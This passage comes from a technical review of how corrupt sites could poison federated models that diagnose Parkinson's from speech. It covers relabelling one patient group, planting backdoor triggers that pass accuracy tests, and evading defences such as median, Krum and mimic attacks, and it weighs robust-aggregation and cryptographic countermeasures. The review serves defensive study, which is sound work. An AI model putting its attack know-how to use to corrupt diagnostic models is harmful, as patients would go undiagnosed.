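This is above one half exactly when $p$ is, as long as $a$ is below one half, so the cut-off stays at 0.50. With $a$ at a third, the speaker with a 70% chance of Parkinson's scores 0.57, and the model still flags them. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) use the same formula in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, and *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) extends the result to deep networks.

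So the cut-off moves when a site's wrong labels favour one diagnosis. A site with less than half the weight would move it by changing only its patients' labels but not by swapping all its labels, even though swapping them all would create about twice as many errors.

Random errors still do harm because they squeeze all the scores into the range from $a$ to $1-a$, which shrinks the difference between two speakers by a factor of $1-2a$. To detect the smaller difference as reliably, the model needs roughly $1/(1-2a)^2$ times as much data, or nine times as much when $a$ is a third. Few collections of patients' speech could supply that much extra data.

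### Harm concentrated in one group

The calculations so far assume that the corrupted site's recordings look like everyone else's. If they don't, $a$ has to vary with the recording. Let $a(x)$ be the corrupted site's share of the training weight among recordings similar to $x$. The model then learns

$$q(x) = \bigl(1-a(x)\bigr)\,p(x).$$

An attacker could therefore harm one group and leave overall accuracy nearly unchanged. Suppose sites are weighted by number of speakers and the Spanish site relabels only its female patients. That site has 50 of the 175 women in the three corpora, so $a$ is 28.6% for women. If the model can distinguish women's voices from men's, $a$ is zero for men. The cut-off then rises to 0.70 for women and stays at 0.50 for men. Under the same assumption about how $p$ varies, sensitivity for women falls from 75% to 51%, while accuracy across all speakers falls from 75%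 to 73%.

Language could concentrate the harm even more. If the German site relabelled its patients and the model could recognise German recordings, $a$ would be 1 for German speakers, however little weight the site had. The model would miss every German patient and work normally for the others. In practice, the model would separate the languages less cleanly, partly because everyone in the study repeated the same syllables.

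Honest labeling mistakes may also be concentrated in one group of patients. A clinic that overlooks early Parkinson's labels its mildest cases healthy, so the model learns to miss those cases. *Risk bounds for PU learning under Selected At Random assumption* (2022) studies this kind of error, in which the chance of a missing label depends on the person's characteristics. Such errors can change the ranking of patients as well as their scores, so a single new threshold can no longer correct them.

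Other work supports the earlier finding that heterogeneous data help a deliberate attacker. In *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) warn that attackers can exploit skewed local updates and that heterogeneous data weaken the usual defences. *FedGraph* (2026) reports that uneven data made backdoors in language models more effective, although the attacks also worked well when the data were evenly distributed.

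### What the formulas leave out

The formulas describe a model that can represent the learned probabilities exactly. A simpler model can only approximate them, so even random errors can move the boundary. Van Rooyen and colleagues cite a proof by Long and Servedio that, for some datasets a linear model could separate perfectly, any amount of random label flipping reduces the model to guessing if it is trained with certain standard loss functions (the penalties that training is meant to minimise). One remedy is a more flexible model, and another is a symmetric loss, for which the penalties under all possible labels add up to a constant. With a symmetric loss and unlimited data, uniform random errors leave the best classifier unchanged, according to *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026). The Parkinson's study used cross-entropy, which isn't symmetric.

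The Parkinson's network has about five million parameters, and each training run used only about 340 speakers, so the network could memorise the wrong labels one by one without learning any average probability. Its answer for a new patient might then depend on whether the most similar training speakers were among those relabelled. The calculated cut-offs describe a general tendency, and individual results could vary widely around it.

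The formulas also assume that federated training produces the same model as central training on the pooled data. But FedAvg averages parameters, which is different from averaging probabilities. In logistic regression, for example, averaging the parameters averages the log-odds, $\ln\bigl(p/(1-p)\bigr)$. Suppose three equally weighted hospitals each train a copy of the model, and a speaker has a 90% chance of Parkinson's. The two honest hospitals' copies correctly give 90%, or log-odds of 2.20. The corrupted hospital's copy, trained on data with nobody labelled "patient", gives 1%, or log-odds of −4.60. The average is −0.07, or a probability of 48%, so the shared model classifies the speaker as healthy. Central training on the same data would have given 60%.

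The corrupted copy would become more confident in the wrong answer with more local training, because nothing in its data contradicts that answer. In the next round, the honest hospitals' updates would move the shared model back towards the right answer. The final result therefore depends on how long each site trains between exchanges, and plain relabelling could do more damage than the formula predicts.

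### Altering the update directly

An attacker who can change only the data must work through the training procedure, which limits what the update can contain. In logistic regression, each recording shifts the model's constant term by an amount proportional to the predicted probability minus the label, a difference that always lies between −1 and 1. A wrong label can reverse the direction of the shift but can't take it past that limit. An attacker who writes the update directly can enter any number, and plain averaging will include it. Shejwalkar and colleagues make a similar point with a function that returns the larger of two inputs. Its slope is always 0 or 1, so no data can produce a slope of 50.

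An attacker who controls a site's model updates can adjust them after every round, whereas one who corrupts the training data beforehand has to predict what will work.

Theorists disagree about how much these advantages matter. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) that in certain personalised federated systems, an attacker can achieve anything with poisoned data that they could with altered updates. A "Byzantine" site is one that may send anything. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024) found that the best guarantees a common class of training methods can offer against arbitrary updates are also the best possible against poisoned data, so by this measure, defending against the stronger attacker does not weaken protection against the weaker one.

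*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) reaches a different conclusion because it examines performance on new data, while the 2024 result concerns how well the model fits the honest sites' training data. A hospital cares more about how the model performs on its next patients, and that performance can suffer if the model depends too heavily on individual training examples.

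A small example shows how that dependence arises. Suppose the server averages the two closest updates and discards the third, as the study's rule does with three sites and one parameter. Hospital A has 100 recordings and sends the value 0, B sends −1, and C sends 0.99. A and C are closest, and their average is 0.495. Now one of A's recordings changes, so that A sends −0.01. A and B are now closest, and their average is −0.505, so changing one unpoisoned recording has reversed the direction of training.

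Boudou and colleagues prove that poisoned data can cause this kind of instability and that altered updates can cause more. With $n$ sites, of which $f$ are bad, the error on new data is larger under altered updates by a factor that grows at least in proportion to

$$\frac{n-f}{\sqrt{f\,(n-2f)}}.$$

This expression equals 2 when one site in three is bad and 3 when seven in 15 are. The proof applies when at least a third of the sites are bad, which includes a federation of three hospitals with one corrupted. In simulations of 15 sites with smaller shares of bad ones, altered updates were still more harmful, but whether the gap grows in the same way is unproven.

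These are worst cases for models with a simple, bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks don't have, and they don't predict how much accuracy a particular hospital would lose. Still, they show that securing the training software is worthwhile even if the server already discards outlying updates. Boudou and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs that each update was correctly computed from data the site committed to in advance. Such proofs would stop an engineer from altering the update but couldn't show that a diagnosis was right.

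### Why a backdoor can pass accuracy tests

The formula with $a(x)$ also explains backdoors. Suppose a corrupted site adds a trigger to some recordings and labels them all healthy, and no other site has recordings with that trigger. The model learns the true probability for ordinary recordings, where $a(x)$ is close to zero, but learns to predict healthy for every speaker when the trigger is present, because $a(x)$ is then close to 1. A test on ordinary patients contains no triggers, so its result hardly changes.

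The site's weight matters much less for a backdoor than it did for relabelled patients. When one hospital relabels its patients, honest hospitals have similar recordings with the right labels, and their updates counteract the false labels in every round. No honest recording contains the trigger, so nothing in the honest data corrects the model's response to it. A lower weight therefore delays the backdoor but may not prevent it. Suppose one parameter responds only to the trigger, and a corrupted site raises it by 0.3 in each round. With a third of the weight, the site raises the shared parameter by 0.1 per round, and it reaches 1.0 after ten rounds. With a tenth of the weight, it takes 34 rounds.

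*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) shows that if a share $\rho$ of the training data contains the trigger, the model's error on ordinary data is at most $1/(1-\rho)$ times its error on the mixed training data, plus a term that shrinks as the trigger moves further from normal data. When $\rho$ is 5%, the multiplier is only about 1.05. For data with the trigger, the multiplier is $1/\rho$, or 20, so the theory gives an attacker who plants the trigger rarely to avoid detection a much weaker guarantee that it will work.

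A trigger that is far from normal data in this statistical sense can still be too faint to notice. If ordinary recordings never vary in some respect, even a tiny change in that respect is unusual. Small medical datasets allow many such changes. The Parkinson's study describes each speaker with 4,608 numbers, but 376 speakers can vary in at most 375 independent directions, which leaves more than 4,200 in which the training data don't vary at all. It is uncertain whether a real sound could produce such a change, because the sound would first have to pass through the wav2vec 2.0 network that computes the numbers.

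The model also needs spare capacity to learn the exception. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) describes a backdoored model as "learning two classifiers in one" and proves that, in its setting, an attack is possible only if the model can memorise something beyond the main task. Large networks usually can. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor with almost no effect on how the model handles ordinary inputs. A person who submits one false recording can therefore barely move the diagnostic cut-off but might, in theory, plant a backdoor. The proof assumes the attacker can make the example as strong as needed, which may be hard with a real recording.

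In federated learning, a backdoor also has to survive averaging. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies federated backdoors by how far the malicious updates deviate from the honest ones. The server can detect large deviations and reject them or limit their effect. Small deviations are harder to detect but embed the backdoor only weakly, so a little further training on clean data can remove it. Some deviations in between may make a backdoor hard both to detect and to remove. With plain averaging, the attacker doesn't need to find that middle range, and one malicious site out of 20 was enough in the paper's image experiments. The attacker in the paper knew every honest update in advance, which is more than a real hospital insider would normally know, especially under secure aggregation.

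Some triggers occur naturally. Fenaux and colleagues call these semantic backdoors and give the example of green cars in a set of photographs. In speech, a faulty microphone that hums could create one by accident, because a model can learn the sound of a room or a device instead of signs of disease. If a hospital used the microphone only for healthy volunteers, the model could later label as healthy any patient whose recording has the same hum. The hospital's own test recordings would not reveal the error if they had the same pattern, because the hum would always predict the right answer. Someone would have to test the model on patients recorded with the faulty microphone to find the error.

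## Averaging rules that limit a bad site, and their limits

A server that takes a plain average has no defence against a site that makes up its update. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that under any fixed set of non-zero weights, one attacker who knows the other updates can set the average to any value. For example, if two of three equally weighted hospitals send 0.9 and 1.1 and the attacker wants an average of −5, the attacker sends −17.

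Robust aggregation replaces the average of hospitals' updates with a rule that limits the effect of outliers. Such rules work well when honest hospitals send similar updates, but hospitals that differ in language, equipment or patients often send dissimilar ones.

### The rules on small numbers

Suppose three hospitals each send a change to one parameter. The two honest hospitals send 0.9 and 1.1, so the right answer is 1.0. The third is corrupt and sends −10, which moves the plain average to −2.67.

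The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the sites' values for each parameter separately, here 0.9. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. If it drops one value at each end, it equals the median when there are three hospitals and averages the middle eight values when there are ten.

Norm clipping measures the length (norm) of each whole update, scales down any that exceeds a limit, and then averages. With a limit of 1.5, the −10 becomes −1.5 and the average is 0.17, so clipping reduces the damage without removing it. The operator has to choose the limit. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, describes a method called FLAME that sets the limit at the median length of the updates. Here that is 1.1, which would give an average of 0.3.

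The table adds a second case, in which the honest hospitals disagree more.

| Rule | Honest 0.9 and 1.1, corrupt −10 | Honest 0.2 and 1.4, corrupt −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the honest hospitals (the target) | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Plain average of all three | −2.67 | −2.80 |
| Median, or trimmed mean dropping one value at each end | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Norm clipping at 1.5, then averaging | 0.17 | 0.03 |

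Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates and keeps just one. The operator first sets $f$, the number of bad sites the rule should withstand. For each of the $n$ updates, the server adds up the squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, then adopts the update with the lowest total. Suppose five hospitals send 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 and −10, and $f$ is 1, so each total covers the two nearest neighbours. The totals are 0.10, 0.05, 0.08, 0.20 and about 235, so the server adopts 0.9, whereas the average of the four honest updates is 1.025.

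Krum ignores distant updates because two attackers could otherwise work together to get a bad update chosen. Suppose three honest hospitals send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, one attacker sends −100, and a second sends −24.25, which is the average of all five values. A rule that chose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others would choose −24.25, because the average always minimizes that total.

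Krum keeps only one hospital's update in each round and discards the rest. MultiKrum, a common variant, averages the several updates with the lowest totals. In the example above, averaging the four updates with the lowest totals, out of five, gives exactly the honest average.

### How many honest hospitals a rule needs

All these comparisons depend on an honest majority. If half the sites are corrupt and agree with each other, the server has no way to distinguish them from the honest half. The number of sites must therefore exceed twice the number of corrupt ones ($2f$), which means at least three sites to withstand one corrupt site and five to withstand two. According to the theory papers, this is enough for the median and the trimmed mean, although Zhang and colleagues list a slightly stricter condition that would require four sites to withstand one corrupt site.

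Krum's original proof requires at least $2f+3$ sites to tolerate $f$ bad ones, which means five sites for one bad site and seven for two. With three sites and $f=1$, the formula gives each update no neighbours, so every total is zero and Krum cannot choose between the updates. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, analyse a version that counts one more neighbour and prove that it needs only an honest majority. They also give the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, nine years after its introduction. Bulyan, which runs Krum repeatedly to select updates and then trims them parameter by parameter, needs $4f+3$ sites, or seven for one bad site.

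The Parkinson's study had three sites, which was enough for a median to withstand one bad hospital but too few for the original Krum. The Barcelona study had two, so comparing updates could not have protected it.

An unweighted median counts every hospital equally, regardless of how much data it reports. A hospital that accidentally reports 1,000 speakers instead of 100 therefore gains no influence, but a hospital with 20 patients counts as much as one with 2,000. Weighting the median by reported size would make it vulnerable to misreporting again, because any site with more than half the weight would determine the result alone.

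### When honest hospitals disagree

In the second case in the table, the median is 0.2, although the average of the honest values is 0.8. The attack is limited because the median stays within the range of honest values. But the corrupt hospital can still push it toward either end of that range, since sending +10 would have moved the median to 1.4. The further apart the honest values are, the larger this effect can be.

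Robust rules can do harm even when nobody attacks. Suppose three German and two Czech hospitals train a model, and one parameter should rise by 1 for German speech and fall by 1 for Czech. The average change is 0.2, but the median is 1, so the Czech hospitals have no influence on that parameter. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) measured this effect with 20 honest sites and images of handwritten digits. When the sites held different digits and some digits were rare, averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9% and the median 80.4%. When the digits were evenly mixed, all three reached at least 97.7%.

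An averaging rule that uses only the numbers hospitals send cannot distinguish a backdoor from a speech feature found at only one hospital if both produce the same numbers. In the previous section's example, a corrupted hospital sent an increase of 0.3 per round for a parameter that responded only to the trigger, and plain averaging raised the parameter by 0.1. The two honest hospitals would send 0, so the median would be 0 and the backdoor would not grow. Now suppose the parameter responds to a sound that occurs only in Czech, and the hospital sending 0.3 is the only one with Czech patients. The median is again 0, and the model learns nothing about the sound.

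### The smallest error a rule can guarantee

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, measure a rule's robustness by comparing its error with the disagreement among honest sites. If $H$ is the set of honest sites, $x_i$ the update from site $i$, $\bar{x}_H$ the honest average and $F$ the rule's output, the rule has robustness coefficient $\kappa$ when

$$\lVert F - \bar{x}_H \rVert^2 \le \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{i \in H} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_H \rVert^2$$

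for every possible set of updates. The right-hand side is $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates, so a smaller $\kappa$ is better. No rule can have a $\kappa$ below

$$\frac{f}{n-2f}.$$

With one bad site, this floor is 1 for three hospitals, one third for five and one eighth for ten.

Suppose two of three hospitals send 0 and the third sends 1. If the third is corrupt, the average of the honest values is 0. If one of the first two is corrupt and has copied the other, the honest average is 0.5. The server can't tell these cases apart, so a rule that correctly returns 0 in the first case is off by 0.5 in the second. Karimireddy and colleagues call this copying a mimic attack. It requires no unusual values, so an outlier test can't detect it.

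For three hospitals with one bad, the median has the lowest $\kappa$ possible, which is 1. It always lies between the two honest values, so its distance from their average is at most half the gap between them. The second case in the table reaches that limit, with an error of 0.6 and a gap of 1.2. For five hospitals with one bad, Bareilles and colleagues bound $\kappa$ between 1 and 7.8 for Krum and between 1.3 and 4.4 for MultiKrum, well above the lowest possible value of one third.

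Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, in which the server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies a robust rule to the group averages. These averages differ less from one another than single updates do, but a bad site spoils the average for its whole group. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, Krum with groups of two needs more than eight sites to withstand one bad site.

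Allouah and colleagues propose nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest updates, including itself. If the honest values are 0.2 and 1.4 and the corrupt value is −10, mixing gives 0.8, 0.8 and −4.9. The median of these is 0.8, which equals the honest average. However, an attacker can do much more damage by sending −0.9. The honest 0.2 is then closer to the corrupt value than to 1.4, so mixing gives −0.35, 0.8 and −0.35, and the median is −0.35. Without mixing, the median would have been 0.2. The method's guarantee improves as the share of bad sites shrinks, so it suits a federation of 20 hospitals better than one of three.

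### What the floor means for sites in different languages

An error in one round matters less if later rounds correct it, so the more important question is how far the finished model can be from the best one for the honest sites. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, prove a lower bound on this error. They describe heterogeneous data with two numbers. $G$ measures how strongly the honest sites' data pull the parameters in different directions even at the model that suits them best on average. $B$ measures how quickly the disagreement grows as the model moves away from that point. No training method can guarantee an excess error, measured by the honest sites' training loss, below

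$$\frac{f\,G^2}{8\mu\,\bigl(n-(2+B^2)f\bigr)},$$

where $\mu$ describes how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The method also needs more than $(2+B^2)f$ sites, or it can guarantee nothing.

If $B$ is 0, this condition requires a majority of sites to be honest. If $B$ is 1, a federation needs at least four sites to withstand one bad one. The bound also rises steeply near the limit. With one bad site, raising $B^2$ from 0 to 0.9 makes the bound ten times as large for three hospitals, but only about 13% larger for ten.

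For a federation with one German, one Spanish and one Czech hospital, $G$ reflects real differences in how the disease sounds in each language and how each clinic records it. More recordings at each hospital would reduce random variation in the updates but would not remove these differences. Adding hospitals would help by increasing $n$, especially if each language had several. Using a speech task that varies less between languages, such as repeating "pa-ta-ka", would also help. Training a separate model for each language would remove much of the disagreement, but each hospital would then have no others to be compared with.

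This bound, like those of Boudou and colleagues, describes the worst case for a simple, bowl-shaped loss. Nobody appears to have measured $G$ or $B$ for a federation of clinical speech sites, although the honest sites could estimate both during a trial run.

### When the plain average does better

The guarantees above hold whatever a bad site sends. A hospital with wrong labels but working software can't send just anything, because its update still comes from ordinary training. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that this limit changes which rule is best.

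Suppose the honest hospitals send 0.2 and 1.4, as before, and the third has mislabelled its patients and sends −0.4. The average is 0.4 and the median is 0.2, so the average is closer to the right answer of 0.8. If the honest hospitals instead send 0.9 and 1.1, the right answer is 1.0, and the median of 0.9 is closer than the average of 0.53. When honest sites differ a lot, a robust rule may discard useful information from one of them, which does more harm than the limited effect of the wrong labels.

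Peng and colleagues prove a bound on the plain average's error that depends on $\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the share of poisoned sites. For a robust rule, the corresponding factor is at best $\delta^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ when $\delta$ is at most a third. If poisoned labels move a site's update about as far from the honest average as the most unusual honest update, the robust rule's bound is nine times the plain average's when one of three sites is poisoned, and about 1.6 times when one of ten is. In their image experiments with one poisoned site out of ten, the plain average was the most accurate of five rules when every site held a single class. When all sites had similar data, it was the least accurate for the simplest model.

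Some clinical federations come close to the first arrangement, such as one where a neurology clinic contributes only patients and a research centre contributes only healthy volunteers. Plain averaging is defensible if such a federation controls its training software well and worries mainly about diagnostic mistakes, but it leaves the federation open to anyone who can alter an update. Clipping with a generous limit might be a reasonable compromise, since it would leave ordinary updates unchanged but still shrink a value of −10.

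### The distance rule in the Barcelona study

Blazquez-Folch and colleagues combined FedAvg with a rule they call IDA, which they describe as robust to outlying models. They expand the name as "Iterative Data Aggregation", but the method they cite is called inverse distance aggregation, which describes it better. The server first takes the unweighted average $\bar{w}$ of the $K$ local models. It then gives site $k$ the weight

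$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\left(\lVert \bar{w} - w_k \rVert_1 + \epsilon\right)^{-1},$$

where $w_k$ is the site's model, the distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all parameters, $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and $Z$ makes the weights add up to 1. Sites far from the average should therefore count for less.

The study had only two sites, and two points are always equally far from their midpoint:

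$$\lVert \bar{w} - w_1 \rVert_1 = \lVert \bar{w} - w_2 \rVert_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w_1 - w_2 \rVert_1.$$

Each site therefore gets a weight of one half in every round, regardless of how the models differ, so the weights don't indicate which site is corrupt.

IDA can even make matters worse. In the second scenario, one site had 10% of the participants and the other had 90%. FedAvg would weight the sites by those shares, but IDA weights them equally, which gives the small site five times as much influence as it would have under FedAvg. If the large site sent 1 for some parameter and the small site was corrupt and sent −10, FedAvg would give −0.1 and IDA would give −4.5.

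Even without any corruption, equal weighting may have contributed to the large improvement at the small site and the loss of specificity at the large one. Blazquez-Folch and colleagues credit IDA with reducing the effects of heterogeneous data, but they report only one set of federated results, with the rules combined, so each rule's contribution is unknown.

More sites would help only partly. With 0.9, 1.1 and −10, IDA gives the corrupt hospital 20% of the weight, and the result is −1.20, better than −2.67 but still far from 1.0. If the corrupt hospital sends −1,000, it still gets 20%, and the result is about −199. In general, the weight of a single site very far from the others approaches

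$$\frac{1}{(K-1)^2+1},$$

which is a half for two sites, a fifth for three and about 1% for ten. Because this weight never reaches zero, a large enough number can still move the model anywhere. IDA would need an additional limit on the size of updates to be robust in the sense of the theory above.

### Trusted recordings at the server

The server no longer needs an honest majority if it has reliable data of its own. FLTrust, one of the defences that Zhang and colleagues describe, works as follows:

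1. The server trains the shared model on a small, clean dataset and obtains its own update.
2. It calculates the cosine of the angle between that update and each site's. The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Negative values become 0.
3. It rescales every site's update to the length of its own.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, using the cosines as weights.

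Suppose a model has two parameters and the server's own update is (1, 0). Hospital A sends (0.8, 0.6) and gets a weight of 0.8, hospital B sends (0.6, −0.8) and gets a weight of 0.6, and a corrupt hospital sends (−10, 0) and gets a weight of 0. The weighted average is about (0.71, 0). The method could work even if there were only two hospitals and one was corrupt.

The model then depends heavily on the server's dataset. If that dataset contains only German speech, a Czech hospital whose model update is at right angles to the server's has no influence, however good its recordings are. A clinical dataset would need both patients and healthy speakers in every language and speech task, including mild cases, with carefully confirmed diagnoses. Both groups would have to be recorded with the same equipment and in the same rooms, or the server's own model might learn differences in recording conditions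 instead of signs of disease.

Recordings of healthy volunteers are the easiest to obtain, but training the server's model on them alone would teach it to label everyone healthy. The server's update would then agree best with that of a hospital that had relabelled its patients as healthy, and the rule would give the corrupted site more weight.

The speakers would also have to agree to central use of their recordings, which federated learning was supposed to avoid. Open licences cover only about a tenth of the speakers with dysarthria in the collection of Muller and colleagues. A federation could instead pay for a small new collection and use it only for testing. With 50 patients in the test set and a model sensitivity of 75%, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way. Such a test could detect the 21-point drop calculated for a relabelled Czech site, but not a five-point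 drop. The federation would need a test set for each language, and these sets still wouldn't reveal a backdoor unless they contained its trigger.

Another option is to have the hospitals test the models themselves. Konstantin, Zachow and Mukhopadhyay (2026) point out in *Beyond Parameter Space* that two models with similar parameters can make quite different predictions, so distances between updates are a poor guide to behaviour. Their system, LIGHTYEAR, has no central server. Each site receives the other sites' models, compares their predictions with those of its own model on private validation data, and averages only the models that agree well enough with its own.

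Letting each hospital choose which of the others' models to use suits a small group whose patients differ, because a Czech hospital could reject a model that fails on Czech speech without excluding it for everyone else. But every hospital must send its model to every other, so ten hospitals need 90 transmissions per round instead of ten uploads to a server. Each hospital can also examine all the others' models for information about patients. And a hospital with systematically wrong labels would tend to choose models that share its mistakes.

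### Privacy protection and inspection

Most of these rules need access to each site's update, but secure aggregation is designed to show the server only the sum. A sum of −8 could come from hospitals sending 0.9, 1.1 and −10 or three similar values around −2.67, so the server cannot use it to compute a median, a Krum score or a cosine similarity. The sites could clip their own updates before encrypting them, but an attacker would skip this step unless the protocol required proof of clipping.

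In principle, a server could compare the sums of small groups. Nine hospitals might form three groups of three, with secure aggregation inside each group, and the server would take the median of the three results. This withstands one bad hospital. Two bad hospitals in different groups could defeat it, whereas a median of nine visible updates would withstand four. Grouping also weakens privacy, because each hospital's update is hidden among three instead of nine.

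Differential privacy has a more mixed effect on poisoning. It limits how much one person's data, including false data, can change the result. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1 and a $\delta$ of zero, one person's recordings can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, which is useful protection against a single false recording submitted through an app. For ten people's recordings, the factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee provides little protection when a whole hospital is corrupt.

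Some defences use clipping and noise directly against backdoors. FLAME first groups updates by direction to remove suspicious ones, then clips the rest and adds noise meant to be just enough to erase a backdoor. CRFL, another method in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, clips the shared model and adds noise to it during training, which lets it certify that a sufficiently limited backdoor would not change a given prediction. A weak backdoor and a subtle sign of disease both depend on small differences in the parameters, so noise that erases the backdoor could also obscure the sign of disease.

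Noise makes inspection harder if the sites add it themselves. Suppose two honest hospitals would send 0.9 and 1.1, and each adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. Their typical distance from their average rises from 0.1 to about 0.7, and the largest error that the median allows rises with it. An attacker can send any value in this wider range without standing out, and needn't add any noise. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, built attacks that substantially damaged such systems even when the server used MultiKrum or a trimmed mean. They also note that failed training is hard to repeat because the honest sites have already used up their privacy allowance.

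### Checking encrypted updates

Cryptography can let a server check an update without reading it. *VFEFL* (Cai, Han and Meng, 2025) reviews earlier systems of this kind and finds that most require trust in additional parties. Some split each update between two servers that must not cooperate, and others rely on an outside party to distribute keys. Two servers might be acceptable for hospitals if, say, a university ran one and a health authority the other, but someone would have to pay for both and ensure they stayed independent.

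Their own system needs only one server, which trains a baseline model on a clean dataset and sends it to the hospitals. Each hospital trains its model, encrypts it, and calculates a weight from how closely the model's direction matches the baseline. It attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the calculation is correct without revealing the model. The server checks the proofs and can then decrypt only the weighted sum. A hospital whose model points away from the baseline gets no weight, and one that multiplies its model by ten gains no influence, because its weight shrinks in proportion. The server learns each hospital's weight, which reveals a little about that hospital's model.

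Encryption adds no noise, and without attackers the system was about as accurate as FedAvg. The system is slow, though. In a laptop test on handwritten digits, local training took 99 seconds per round. Encrypting the model and producing the proof took another 88 seconds, not counting a 129-second step that a real system could do once in advance. Checking and decryption on the server then took almost 27 minutes.

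The time needed to check an encrypted model depends strongly on the model's size. At the measured rate of about 1.2 seconds per thousand parameters, checking one hospital's model would take around five seconds for the Barcelona network, which has about 4,000 parameters. For the Parkinson's network, which has about five million, it would take more than an hour and a half per hospital in every round, before decryption. Such a system is therefore practical mainly for small networks trained on acoustic features, unless a faster computer or better cryptography makes the check much faster.

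Its mathematical guarantee also has two weaknesses. Cai and colleagues prove that the final model stays within a fixed distance of the best one, however many sites are malicious. The proof assumes that the server's data and all the hospitals' data come from the same distribution, which would not be true of hospitals working in different languages. The allowed distance is also twice the length of the best model's parameter vector, so even a model with every parameter set to zero would meet the guarantee.

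## Poisoning experiments on speech and audio models

No published experiment appears to have poisoned a model trained on patients' speech, whether federated or centralized. The earlier figures for a hospital that relabels its patients are therefore calculations that nobody has checked on a real model. Anyone with the three existing Parkinson's corpora that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used could test these figures by relabeling one site's patients, repeating the training and measuring how far sensitivity falls.

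The experiments closest to federated learning on health speech use recordings of healthy people. They show that backdoors can work very well in speech models and that some defences stop them, but most of the experiments involve far more recordings, sites or classes than a clinical federation would have.

### Wrong labels in federated audio models

*FedMLAC* (Bai, Rana and colleagues, 2025) tested a federated system on four public datasets. One contains short spoken commands from 2,618 people, two contain emotional speech by actors (10 in IEMOCAP and 91 in CREMA-D), and one contains city sounds such as sirens and drilling. The team treated each speaker as a separate site and divided the city sounds among 50 sites.

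The experiment had no attacker, although the paper calls its corrupted data "poisoning". The team gave 10%, 30% or 50% of the training examples a wrong label and tested the models on correct labels. They set an error rate for the training data as a whole and did not specify what share of sites was corrupt, so the experiment resembles careless labelling at every site more than bad data from one hospital.

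In this system, each site keeps a private model and trains a small shared model alongside it. The private model learns from the site's labels and from the shared model's predictions. The shared model learns only from the private model's predictions, and it is the only one that the site sends to the server. The server then combines the shared models one layer at a time:

1. It takes the plain average of all the sites' parameters for that layer.
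2. It measures how far each site's parameters lie from this average.
3. It discards a fixed share of the sites with the largest distances and a fixed share with the smallest.
4. It averages the remaining sites, weighted by their amount of data.

The table shows accuracy for the commands and F1-scores, as percentages, for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Training | No wrong labels | 10% wrong | 30% wrong | 50% wrong |
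|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | FedAvg | 80.2 | 79.3 | 74.7 | 69.7 |
| | FedMLAC | 84.6 | 84.1 | 81.6 | 77.1 |
| IEMOCAP | FedAvg | 48.5 | 47.3 | 43.2 | 24.2 |
| | FedMLAC | 52.0 | 51.1 | 48.5 | 36.3 |
| CREMA-D | FedAvg | 60.8 | 58.2 | 55.5 | 47.0 |
| | FedMLAC | 63.0 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| City sounds | FedAvg | 53.4 | 50.9 | 42.7 | 35.2 |
| | FedMLAC | 55.6 | 54.6 | 50.4 | 45.0 |

With 30% wrong labels, FedMLAC lost between 2.5 and 5.3 points, while FedAvg lost between 5.3 and 10.8. When the team replaced the server's pruning with ordinary averaging, FedMLAC lost 3.5 to 7.3 points. Pruning therefore accounts for about a fifth of the advantage over FedAvg on the commands and about two thirds on CREMA-D. The rest presumably comes from training two models together.

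Some of these differences are too small to trust. On IEMOCAP, pruning reduced the loss at 30% by less than one point, while scores varied by five to six points between runs. For the commands with 50% wrong labels, the paper reports a loss without pruning of 8.5 points in its text but 7.2 in its table. The loss with pruning was 7.5 points, so it is unclear whether pruning helped.

This test was unlikely to show the full value of pruning. Pruning relies on differences between sites, and no site stands out if all of them have about the same share of wrong labels. An experiment with wrong labels at only a few sites would better represent a hospital with bad data.

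Bai and colleagues also added white noise to the recordings. When the speech had only ten times the energy of the noise, accuracy on the commands fell by 13.3 points with FedMLAC and 18.9 with FedAvg. FedMLAC did almost as well without pruning, with a drop of 13.5 points. The paper doesn't make clear whether the test recordings were noisy too. If they were, part of the drop comes from a harder test rather than damaged training.

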